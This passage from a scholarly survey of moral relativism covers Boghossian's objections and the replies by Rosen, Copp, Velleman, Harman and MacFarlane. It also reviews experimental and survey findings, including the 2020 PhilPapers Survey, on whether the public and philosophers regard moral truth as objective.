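Boghossian asks what would make these commands moral, since "Do not strike a guest!" could equally be advice to people who fear the guest's family. He thinks the difference would have to lie in how people accept the command, and in 2006 he found it far from clear that they accept moral commands in any distinctive way. Rosen offered an answer for rules about belief. He proposed that such a rule belongs to a person's code of evidence if she accepts it because following it leads to true beliefs, and is committed to dropping it if she finds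 that it doesn't. Boghossian objected that children follow rules of evidence without accepting them in this way. He also pointed out that a person who accepts her rules because they lead to true beliefs must think that conflicting rules lead to error, so she cannot regard all codes as equally correct.

A moral version of Rosen's proposal would have the same problem. If the villagers accept their rule because it keeps the peace, they have to regard a rule that starts fights as worse. But a relativist can identify moral commands by how people react to a breach instead of why they accept the command. A command would belong to a moral code if those who accept it blame and resent people who break it, and feel guilty when they break it themselves. Boghossian himself came close to this answer in 2022, when he wrote that the minimal core of the concept "wrong" is its connection with criticism, blame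 and resentment.

His second objection is that commands cannot give permission. The code across the bay allows a host to strike a guest who insults the host's dead parents, but does not require him to. Rosen had suggested expressing permissions as commands that offer a choice, such as "If she insults your parents, strike her or do not strike her!" Nobody could disobey that command, so it is hard to see what issuing it would achieve. For rules about belief, Rosen proposed commanding people either to believe something or to suspend judgement. Boghossian answered that a permission to believe something does not even require anyone to consider the question.

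The objection shows that a code needs more than a list of commands, but not that it needs propositions. The code can express much of the permission across the bay as an exception to the prohibition: "Do not strike a guest unless she insults your dead parents!" It can also command third parties not to punish the host. Or it can include a list of permissions, as in the system of Makinson and van der Torre, where the permissions are no more true or false than the commands.

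Boghossian considers his final objection probably the most important. People usually state their codes in sentences like "Stealing is wrong", which differs from "Paul's stealing Mark's car is wrong" only in being more general. If "Stealing is wrong" means "Don't steal!", the sentence about Paul must mean "Don't steal Mark's car, Paul!" But a command makes no claim about the world, so the absence of absolute moral facts cannot make it false, and the relativist has no false judgment to replace.

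This assumes that "Stealing is wrong" is itself the rule. Copp's theory shows that a relativist need not agree. In that theory, the rule is a command and the moral claim is a proposition about the rule. A relativist can likewise say that "Striking guests is wrong" and "Striking this guest is wrong" are both claims about what the village's commands forbid. Since the claims are true or false and the commands are neither, she has a consistent account of what a code is. But on this account every moral judgement is a norm statement, a report of what some code forbids.

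### Codes, circumstances and the charge of nihilism

Boghossian, in *Relativism about Morality*, argues that someone who only reports what moral codes say has stopped making moral judgements. He compares "It's right to educate girls according to my moral code" with "It's wrong to educate girls according to the code of the Taliban". Everyone can accept both, whatever they think about educating girls. If the speaker adds that she accepts the code, she is only stating a fact about her own mind. Boghossian concludes that this kind of relativism amounts to nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, which relativists wanted to avoid.

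He supports the charge with an example from chemistry. People once thought that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. When chemists found that there was no such substance, they could have gone on speaking of "phlogiston according to the old theory", but this would have described the theory and not what happens in a fire. Physicists could keep simultaneity by making it relative to a frame of reference, because a frame of reference is not anyone's opinion about which events are simultaneous. But a moral code contains a community's conception of right and wrong, so saying what is wrong according to the code describes that conception.

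A relativist could avoid this by relativizing to the circumstances of an act instead of to a code. For example, whether a driver ought to help a stranded motorist depends on whether anyone else is around and whether the driver has his own emergency. Whether to leave a tip depends on local custom. Boghossian thinks many claims of this sort are true, but they also hold for everybody, since anyone in the same circumstances ought to do the same thing. He calls this view absolutist relativism, because it explains local differences by a moral truth that is not itself relative.

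Etiquette seems to work this way. Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, says that customs about slurping noodles vary, but that the same rule applies to everyone, which is to follow the local custom. Few people would extend that rule to the treatment of children or minorities, since it would have required someone in Nazi Germany to behave as the people around him did.

Copp's theory looks like a form of absolutist relativism, because it holds that for every society, the justified code is the one that best serves that society's needs. Copp might reply that this principle explains what makes moral claims true and is not itself a moral rule. Even so, the relativists Boghossian has in mind want to avoid any standard that applies to everyone, and Copp does not share that aim.

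Boghossian thus leaves relativists with two options: relativizing to circumstances, which keeps moral judgements but also absolute moral truths, or relativizing to codes, which avoids absolute truths but loses moral judgements. How bad the second outcome is depends partly on what a person expects of morality. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, observes that moral principles are contingent for a relativist, because even if every society accepted the same code, they might not have done so. People who think that anything worth calling morality must include truths for all places and times will regard this as the end of morality. Others may not, but they still need to explain how a villager who says that an act is wrong differs from a visitor who describes the village's rules.

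### Whether a local code gives people reasons

One explanation is that the report gives the villager, but not the visitor, a reason to act. Rosen proposed a principle of this kind, that anyone who accepts a command has a reason to obey it. Together with this principle, "Our code forbids striking guests" implies that people who accept the code have a reason not to strike guests, even though the sentence is not itself a command.

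Boghossian gave two replies. First, this makes the report no more normative than a remark about the weather, since "It is raining" also implies that I have a reason to act if we add "If it is raining, I have reason to take an umbrella". Second, the principle seems false, because accepting the command to rid the world of fair-haired people does not give a man even a slight reason to do so.

Rosen's weaker fallback principle requires only consistency, so that nobody both accepts a command and disobeys it. But a host who feels like striking his guest can satisfy it by giving up the command. Both principles are also meant to hold for everyone, whatever code they accept. Rosen could allow that because he was defending relativism only about evidence. A moral relativist could perhaps treat them as principles of rationality rather than morality, but she would still rely on facts about what people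 ought to do that are not relative to any code. If such facts are mysterious in morality, they should be mysterious in rationality too.

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), Velleman tries to explain how, if no morality is universally valid, several could each have authority locally. He does not claim to prove relativism. The case for it, he says, is that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and nobody has shown that one set of norms is valid for everyone.

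Velleman answers that reasons guide people from within a point of view. Someone who sees on a map that the bull is in the north field won't run until he realises that *he* is in the north field. Similarly, an outsider uses "wrong for the villagers" to describe the village, while a villager who takes up the village's point of view simply thinks "wrong" and is guided by that thought. Velleman traces this guidance to people's need to make sense of one another. To live together, they must act in ways that others can understand, so they converge on shared ways of acting and feeling, and what counts as a reason depends on these shared ways.

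Velleman's account explains better than Rosen's principles why the villager's thought affects what she does and the visitor's report need not. It less clearly shows that the code is correct for her. A villager who wants others to understand her has a reason to act as they expect, but she would have the same kind of reason to go along with a cruel custom. Velleman can say that some ways of living let people understand one another better than others do, and so he could call a change in a code progress. But if he ranks codes this way, then like Wong and Copp he uses a standard that no community adopted.

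Kusch takes a simpler reply to the charge of nihilism from Harman and Wong. Relativists can use moral words to express approval of a code as well as to report what codes forbid, and Kusch writes the words in capitals when they express approval. A villager who says "It is WRONG to strike her" condemns the blow and every code that permits it. A host across the bay who says "It is not WRONG" rejects that condemnation. This restores moral judgement and disagreement. But both come entirely from the expression of approval, and an expressivist could say the same without mentioning relative truth.

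### Moralities as practices

Boghossian assumed that a code must consist of propositions or commands. In 2013 Harman suggested instead that moralities are like languages and games such as football. People can play a game without being able to state its rules completely, and taking part in a game or a morality is, roughly, being disposed or committed to act in certain ways. On this view, a code is a practice. A description of the practice may be true or false, but people can take part without accepting any description of it.

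Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva objected to this comparison in their book *Relativism*. They argue that people can invent football without already having the concept of football, but cannot negotiate a morality unless they already understand words like "good" and "evil" and know how to apply them. Moral values may therefore not be purely a product of agreement. In *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022), Boghossian defended Harman against them, although he agrees with their general criticism of relativism.

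He notes that their objection resembles W. V. Quine's 1936 argument that logic cannot rest entirely on conventions, because people would need logic to state and apply the conventions. Boghossian replies that people can establish conventions without stating them, as they must have done with the first conventions of language. Without anyone having to say that striking guests is wrong, a village could make a rule against it by punishing those who do it, teaching children not to do it and encouraging anger at offenders.

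Boghossian argues that even if people did need moral concepts first, they would not need any particular moral beliefs. Drawing on Moore's open question, he says that someone can fully understand "wrong" and still doubt that it is wrong to torture people for fun, provided she knows that calling an act wrong criticises it in a distinctive way. So the concept does not limit which acts a convention can forbid. And even if evolution had given everyone certain moral beliefs, that would not make them true. Boghossian concludes that inventors of a morality have more freedom than inventors of football, since a game in which players mostly use their hands is not football. Foot would disagree, because she thought that a rule about clasping one's hands could not be a moral rule if it had no connection to human good or harm.

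This defence weakens Boghossian's own dilemma. If a village can set up a moral norm without words, a relativist need not say that the village's code consists of propositions that people believe, so the puzzles about believing false or incomplete propositions do not arise. But the charge of nihilism remains, because "Our practice forbids it" is a description, just as "Our code forbids it" is.

Harman's comparison with language may help here, because rules of grammar guide speakers although nobody thinks that one grammar is correct for all humanity. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* considers a man who wrongly believes that his own grammar is universal. The paper counts most of his judgements as true, because they are true of his dialect, and counts as false only what he says about people who speak differently. In a related reply to Boghossian, Ram Neta argued that relativism about grammar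 is obviously true and still allows grammatical judgements to guide speakers.

Boghossian answered Neta with another comparison. If a hand pushes a piece of wood from one place to another, it makes no sense to ask whether the movement was valid unless it was a move in a game. The rules about which moves are valid partly define the game. Likewise, a string of sounds is grammatical or ungrammatical only as part of some language.

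Harman's comparison fails here. Two games can coexist because neither has rules about how people play the other, but moral codes often apply to outsiders too. A basketball player who catches the ball does not break the rules of football, and football players have no complaint about her. But when a host across the bay strikes his guest, the villagers judge the blow itself, not as a move in their own game, and say that he should not follow a rule that allows it.

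### Relative truth

Other relativists say that Boghossian left out the best option. Max Kölbel, in *Truth without Objectivity* (2002), and John MacFarlane, in a series of papers from 2003, defended the view that a complete proposition can be true relative to one set of standards and false relative to another. Boghossian explains this view with an unusual treatment of "It is raining" that David Lewis suggested in 1980. On the usual account, someone who says this in New York means that it is raining in New York. On Lewis's account, speakers in New York and Chicago express the same proposition, which mentions no place and can be true relative to one city and false relative to the other.

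MacFarlane's further step was to let truth depend on the person who assesses a claim, and not only on the person who makes it. Suppose a villager says "It is wrong to strike a guest who insults your parents":

| View | As assessed in the village | As assessed across the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | True or false | The same as in the village |
| Harman's formula | True | True, as a claim about the village's framework |
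| Relative truth | True | False |

Under Harman's formula, people across the bay who understand the villager have to agree with her, but if truth is relative to the assessor, they can reject exactly what she said. Relativists who take this second view therefore hope to explain faultless disagreement, in which one person accepts a claim, another denies it, and neither has made a mistake. Boghossian quotes Wright's list of three features that disputes about taste seem to have: the two views are incompatible, neither person has to be at fault, and both can rationally keep their views after learning that they disagree.

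At first sight, relative truth avoids both sides of Boghossian's dilemma. "Striking guests is wrong" is neither false nor incomplete, and the villagers can believe it because it is true by their standards. It isn't a norm statement either. Wright distinguishes judging *by* a standard from judging *what a standard requires*. A visitor who rejects the village's code can say what it requires, but only someone who accepts the code judges by it. Wright thinks relativists should drop Boghossian's phrase "according to code M" because it blurs this distinction.

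Boghossian doubts that a single proposition can be true for one assessor and false for another, since we normally identify what someone believes partly by what would make it true. He also doubts that people who judge by different standards really disagree. If it is raining in New York and dry in Chicago, someone in New York who says "It is raining" does not disagree with someone in Chicago who says "It is not raining", even if one proposition is the negation of the other on Lewis's account.

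MacFarlane answers the second doubt by explaining relative truth partly in terms of when speakers must retract what they said. On his account, a speaker must retract an earlier claim if it is false by her current standards, even if it was true by the standards she had when she made it. Someone who says "It is raining" in New York doesn't take it back after flying to a dry Chicago. But suppose a young man across the bay says that there is nothing wrong with striking an insulting guest, then marries into the village and adopts its code. He will probably say that he was wrong, not that he spoke truly by his old code. Moral claims fit MacFarlane's account better than weather reports do, though a realist can explain the retraction as well by saying that the young man has changed his mind.

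Wright's objection is harder to answer because it brings back the question of what the code is. If particular moral claims are only relatively true, the relativist must explain in what sense the general standards people use to assess them are true. They cannot be absolutely true, or their consequences would be too. If they are true relative to further standards, the same question arises about those. If each standard is true relative to itself, even the cruellest standard counts as true.

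The relativist can reply that only the standards people actually accept count. But a villager might be deciding for the first time whether to accept the rule "Fishing by lamplight is wrong", which her present standards do not cover. Under relativism, she is free to accept it or not. Wright argues that to accept a standard is to take it to be true in some sense. If she accepts the rule, she cannot be taking it to be true relative to her present standards, because it is not true relative to them. So relativists need another notion of truth for the standards, perhaps the thin one that minimalists use. They can then apply that notion to particular claims too, and relative truth becomes what Wright calls an "idle wheel".

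A relativist could say that when the villager accepts the rule, she commits herself to it rather than judging it true, and from then on it is true by her standards. This seems consistent, but it bases morality on a commitment that is neither true nor false, as non-cognitivists do. Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms already allowed a moral claim to hold relative to one system of norms and not another, and he thought that people choose between systems by accepting one, not by finding out which is true.

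Relative truth also makes it hard for a relativist to say that all codes are equal. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2023) lists four commitments of relativism: moral requirements depend on a system of norms, there is or could be more than one such system, these systems give conflicting verdicts, and they are in some sense on a par. It identifies the last as the one that most needs explaining. When a villager assesses the code across the bay by her own standards, she finds its permission to strike guests false. By those standards, she can also truly say that striking guests would be wrong even if her whole village approved of it, because she is judging the imagined village by the standards she has now. The two codes look equal only to someone who judges by neither and just describes how the truth of each depends on its standards.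 That person can report what each community counts as true, but cannot say whether the host should have struck his guest.

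## What philosophers and the public say about moral truth: surveys and experiments, 2003 to today

Many of the theories described so far include a claim about what ordinary speakers mean when they call an act wrong. Ayer thought they express a feeling, Mackie thought they claim an objective prescription, and Copp thought they might have a society's needs in mind. Philosophers have mostly supported such claims by relying on their own sense of the language, but researchers can also ask people.

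Some realists argue that morality seems to ordinary people to be a realm of objective truths, and that this gives us some reason to think it is one. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the presumptive argument. It fails if morality does not seem that way to most people.

No survey can settle whether moral codes are true, because widely held beliefs can be false. Many people, for example, would wrongly say that a heavy stone falls much faster than a light one. People can also be wrong about their own words. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but could not state the rule. So what a villager says about moral truth in general may be poorer evidence of what she means by "wrong" than the way she argues about guests. Surveys hardly test Harman's relativism, because he never meant his formula to describe what speakers have in mind.

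### The first experiments

In 2003 Shaun Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett studied whether people think their moral beliefs apply to everyone. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, objected that this question concerns how widely a rule applies, not what makes it true. Someone could believe that what people ought to do varies from culture to culture, and that this is objectively true.

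Nichols studied views about moral truth more directly in 2004. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, describe one of his experiments, in which John says that it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says that it is not. Participants could answer that John was right, that Fred was right, or that there is no fact of the matter because different cultures believe different things. About 78% chose one of the first two answers. But the answer in Fred's favour began with the statement that hitting people for fun is not okay, while the "no fact" answer included no such condemnation. Some participants may have chosen Fred's side just to condemn hitting.

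That same year, Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children about a similar disagreement, over whether it is okay to hit and kick other children. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94% of the nine-year-olds, said that only one side could be right.

To compare moral statements with other kinds, Goodwin and Darley gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements and asked whether each was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". They then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student could answer, among other things, that the other person was surely mistaken or that perhaps neither of them was mistaken. A statement scored 3 if the student called it true or false and the other person mistaken, 1 if the student called it an opinion and said that neither need be mistaken, and 2 if the answers were mixed.

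In a second experiment, with 76 participants, Goodwin and Darley replaced the true-or-opinion question with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?"

| Kind of statement | Example | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad | 2.56 | 2.60 |
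| Convention | Wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 1.34 | 1.43 |

These averages cover only statements on which the participant had a strong view, so they may overstate how firmly people believe in moral truth. Across all the moral statements, the students in the first experiment called a statement true only 37% of the time on average, and an opinion 62% of the time. The answers also varied widely by subject. Sixty-one per cent called the statement about robbing a bank true, but only 2% said the same of a statement that abortion is permissible, though on average the students mildly agreed with it. Only 13 of the 50 students put all their moral statements in the same category, which is a problem for Mackie and anyone else who thinks that all moral judgements make the same kind of claim.

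The students called statements of convention true 55% of the time, more often than moral ones. They called two statements about traffic, one on driving on the left and one on red lights, true 86% and 80% of the time. The students had been told to assume that everything happened in the United States, so they probably read these sentences as norm statements, reporting American traffic rules. Some may also have read "Robbing a bank is morally bad" as a report of their society's code. If so, their calling it true doesn't show whether they thought the code was correct.

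Goodwin and Darley also considered whether people say "true" when they are confident and "opinion" when they are not. They replied that their students agreed strongly with several statements of taste and still called them opinions, so confidence is not the whole explanation. It may be part of it, since the people who agreed most strongly with moral statements also tended to treat them as more objective, and this link was stronger in the second experiment than in the first.

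### Judges from the Amazon and from outer space

Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that earlier participants had imagined both people in a disagreement as similar to themselves. They compared moral questions to questions about the seasons. Two Americans who disagree about whether January is a winter month cannot both be right, but an American and an Australian can.

In one experiment, 223 students at a New York college read about a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. For each act, they were told that a classmate thought it wrong and someone else thought it permissible. Depending on the participant, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student; a member of the Mamilons, an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial that wants only to increase the number of equilateral pentagons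 in the universe. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in a repeat with 151 students in Singapore. It also appeared when 61 students in South Carolina answered about all three judges side by side, so they apparently thought the three cases deserved different answers.

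Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations. Participants did not treat every disagreement with a Mamilon this way. When the disagreement was about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, they tended to insist that somebody was wrong. They also did not merely mean that the Mamilon had good reasons for a false belief, because they answered differently when asked about reasons. Whether the killer was American or Algerian made little difference. Their answers depended on who was judging him, which is closer to MacFarlane's view that truth depends on the assessor than to the idea that people should follow local custom.

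Taken at face value, these answers indicate that many people doubt that a moral code can be correct for everyone. But the average of 4.4 for the Mamilon is slightly on the side of saying that someone must be wrong, and the answers were so widely spread that participants were probably divided rather than undecided.

Participants may also have assumed that a creature that cares only about pentagons does not understand what it is to kill a child. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, proposed that when people see a harmful act as unjust, they think that anyone who finds it permissible is mistaken. When they changed the experiment to address participants' assumptions about how the alien understood the act, most answers favoured a single correct view. If they are right, Sarkissian's participants were partly making allowances for a judge who did not understand the act. The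 host across the bay, by contrast, knows exactly what a blow does to a guest, so most people who think the blow unjust would presumably say that he is wrong about it.

### What the questions confused

Pölzler and Wright listed ten faults in the earlier experiments. Three of them matter most here:

- Asking whether a moral sentence is true or false tests whether people think it truth-apt, not whether they think its truth objective. A relativist can call "Striking a guest is wrong" true, and an error theorist can call it false.
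- If two people from one culture disagree, a relativist will also say that one of them is wrong, because their shared code settles the matter.
- A question may pick up how certain people are. Somebody who believes in objective moral truth but is unsure what it is may hesitate to call anyone "surely mistaken".

In their own experiment, participants first learned the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about what morality is, and took tests on it. They then chose among descriptions, metaphors and comparisons for morality in general, and interpreted disagreements both in general and about particular sentences, such as one on men who violently punish their children. The answers covered realism, relativism, subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism. Participants who said that only one party to a disagreement could be right then considered a case in which the parties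 came from different cultures, which separated realists from relativists.

Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people, some through an online marketplace and some from an American college, and analysed the responses of the 117 who had answered carefully enough.

| View the answer expressed | About morality in general | About particular sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, without God | 13% | 8% |
| Realism, based on God's will | 10% | 4% |
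| Cultural relativism | 36% | 24% |
| Individual subjectivism | 25% | 42% |
| Error theory | 4% | 9% |
| Non-cognitivism | 19% | 20% |

(Both columns add up to more than 100% in the published results. In the first, this is partly because one of the tasks had no separate answer for non-cognitivism.)

On a separate question, about three-quarters of the answers were that moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning they can be true or false. So most of these participants agreed with cognitivists that moral claims can be true, but disagreed with realists about what makes them true. This counts against the presumptive argument and Mackie's claim that people intend their ordinary moral judgements to be objective.

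There are reasons to doubt the exact percentages. In the task that described each theory in a few sentences, four of the six answers were anti-realist, so choosing at random would have produced 67% anti-realist answers, close to the actual 68%. The participants were not choosing at random, since some theories were far more popular than others, and other tasks gave higher figures. Pölzler and Wright also report that their disagreement questions produced mostly realist answers about science. But the same people answered what should have been the same question differently depending on how it was presented. Only 7% chose individual subjectivism when they read a description of it, while 47% gave the subjectivist answer, that both people are right, when they read about a disagreement.

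Many participants also found the distinctions hard. Only 20% of the students correctly sorted the practice sentences by whether they could be true or false at the first attempt, although most who made mistakes could correct them. The results may therefore reflect what people say after a short course in metaethics more than what they meant by "wrong" before it.

Participants may also have misunderstood the word "true". Pölzler and Wright wanted them to understand truth as a match with the facts, but when they asked about this in a pilot study, the replies showed serious misunderstandings. If participants used "true" in the minimalists' thin sense, a quasi-realist such as Blackburn can accept that three-quarters of them called moral sentences truth-apt. He would add that "It would be wrong even if everyone approved" is itself a moral judgement, so people told to set their moral judgements aside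 are poorly placed to assess it.

### Answers that change with the issue and the audience

Later studies have measured belief in objective moral truth in different ways and have not produced a single figure for how many people hold it. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo ran an experiment to compare Goodwin and Darley's method with Sarkissian's, and to examine how belief in objective morality relates to other beliefs, such as belief in moral progress. The pattern of people's answers seems more consistent than the overall level of belief. In *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to moral statements in very similar patterns. In the two studies in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan*, younger participants attributed less objectivity to moral statements than older ones did.

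Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2024), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, asked instead whether a society's morality can objectively improve, and whether people can have objective moral knowledge or be objectively in error. Most answers were against objectivity. Participants rated morality as less objective than science, and as little or no more objective than social conventions and personal preferences. Goodwin and Darley had found that people rated morality much closer to science.

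People do not consistently treat moral questions as objective or as relative. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) investigate whether this is partly because of how such answers make a person look. Someone who says that each people has its own right and wrong may be stating a theory, or may just be polite. When participants tried to impress someone, their answers depended on whether that person agreed or disagreed with them. But in another experiment, simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them made no difference to their answers. People evidently know what impression a relativist or an objectivist makes, but it is less clear that they choose their answers to make that impression.

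Together, these results fit badly with the theory that everyone who says "wrong" is claiming an objective truth, and equally badly with the theory that everyone means "wrong by our code". Many people may have no settled view. A philosopher can still argue that one account makes the best sense of how people reason, but she can't claim that ordinary people clearly agree with her.

### What philosophers say

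Professional philosophers at least know the distinctions. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| "Moral judgment: cognitivism or non-cognitivism?" | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21%, other 12% | 1,636 |
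| "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26%, other 13% | 1,719 |
| "Morality: non-naturalism, naturalist realism, constructivism, expressivism, or error theory?" | Non-naturalism 27%, naturalist realism 32%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11%, error theory 5%, other 18% | 1,024 |
| "Moral principles: moral generalism or moral particularism?" | Generalism 55%, particularism 34%, other 15% | 984 |

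Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the figures can add up to more than 100%. PhilPapers warns against comparing them directly with those from its 2009 survey, which covered a different population.

More philosophers accept cognitivism than realism because a person can hold, as error theorists do, that moral claims are true or false without holding that any are true. Relativists and constructivists are harder to place. According to the July 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. Only some accounts add that the facts must be independent of what people think and do. By the looser definition, someone counts as a realist if they think the village's code makes "Striking a guest is wrong" true. Some constructivists probably called themselves realists,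 since only 52% of those who answered the third question chose one of its two realist options and nothing else.

The different definitions may also help explain why philosophers look so much more realist than the public. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra also questioned philosophers and philosophy students, and most of those groups' answers were against objectivity too. In that study, an objectively true moral claim had to be true even if the participant or most of her culture believed otherwise.

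The majority view among philosophers is better evidence than the majority view among the public, because philosophers have considered the objections. It is still weak evidence, because a quarter of philosophers considered the same objections and disagree. The last question in the table is the most directly relevant to whole moral codes. A third of those who answered it lean towards particularism, and so share Dancy's doubts about general principles.
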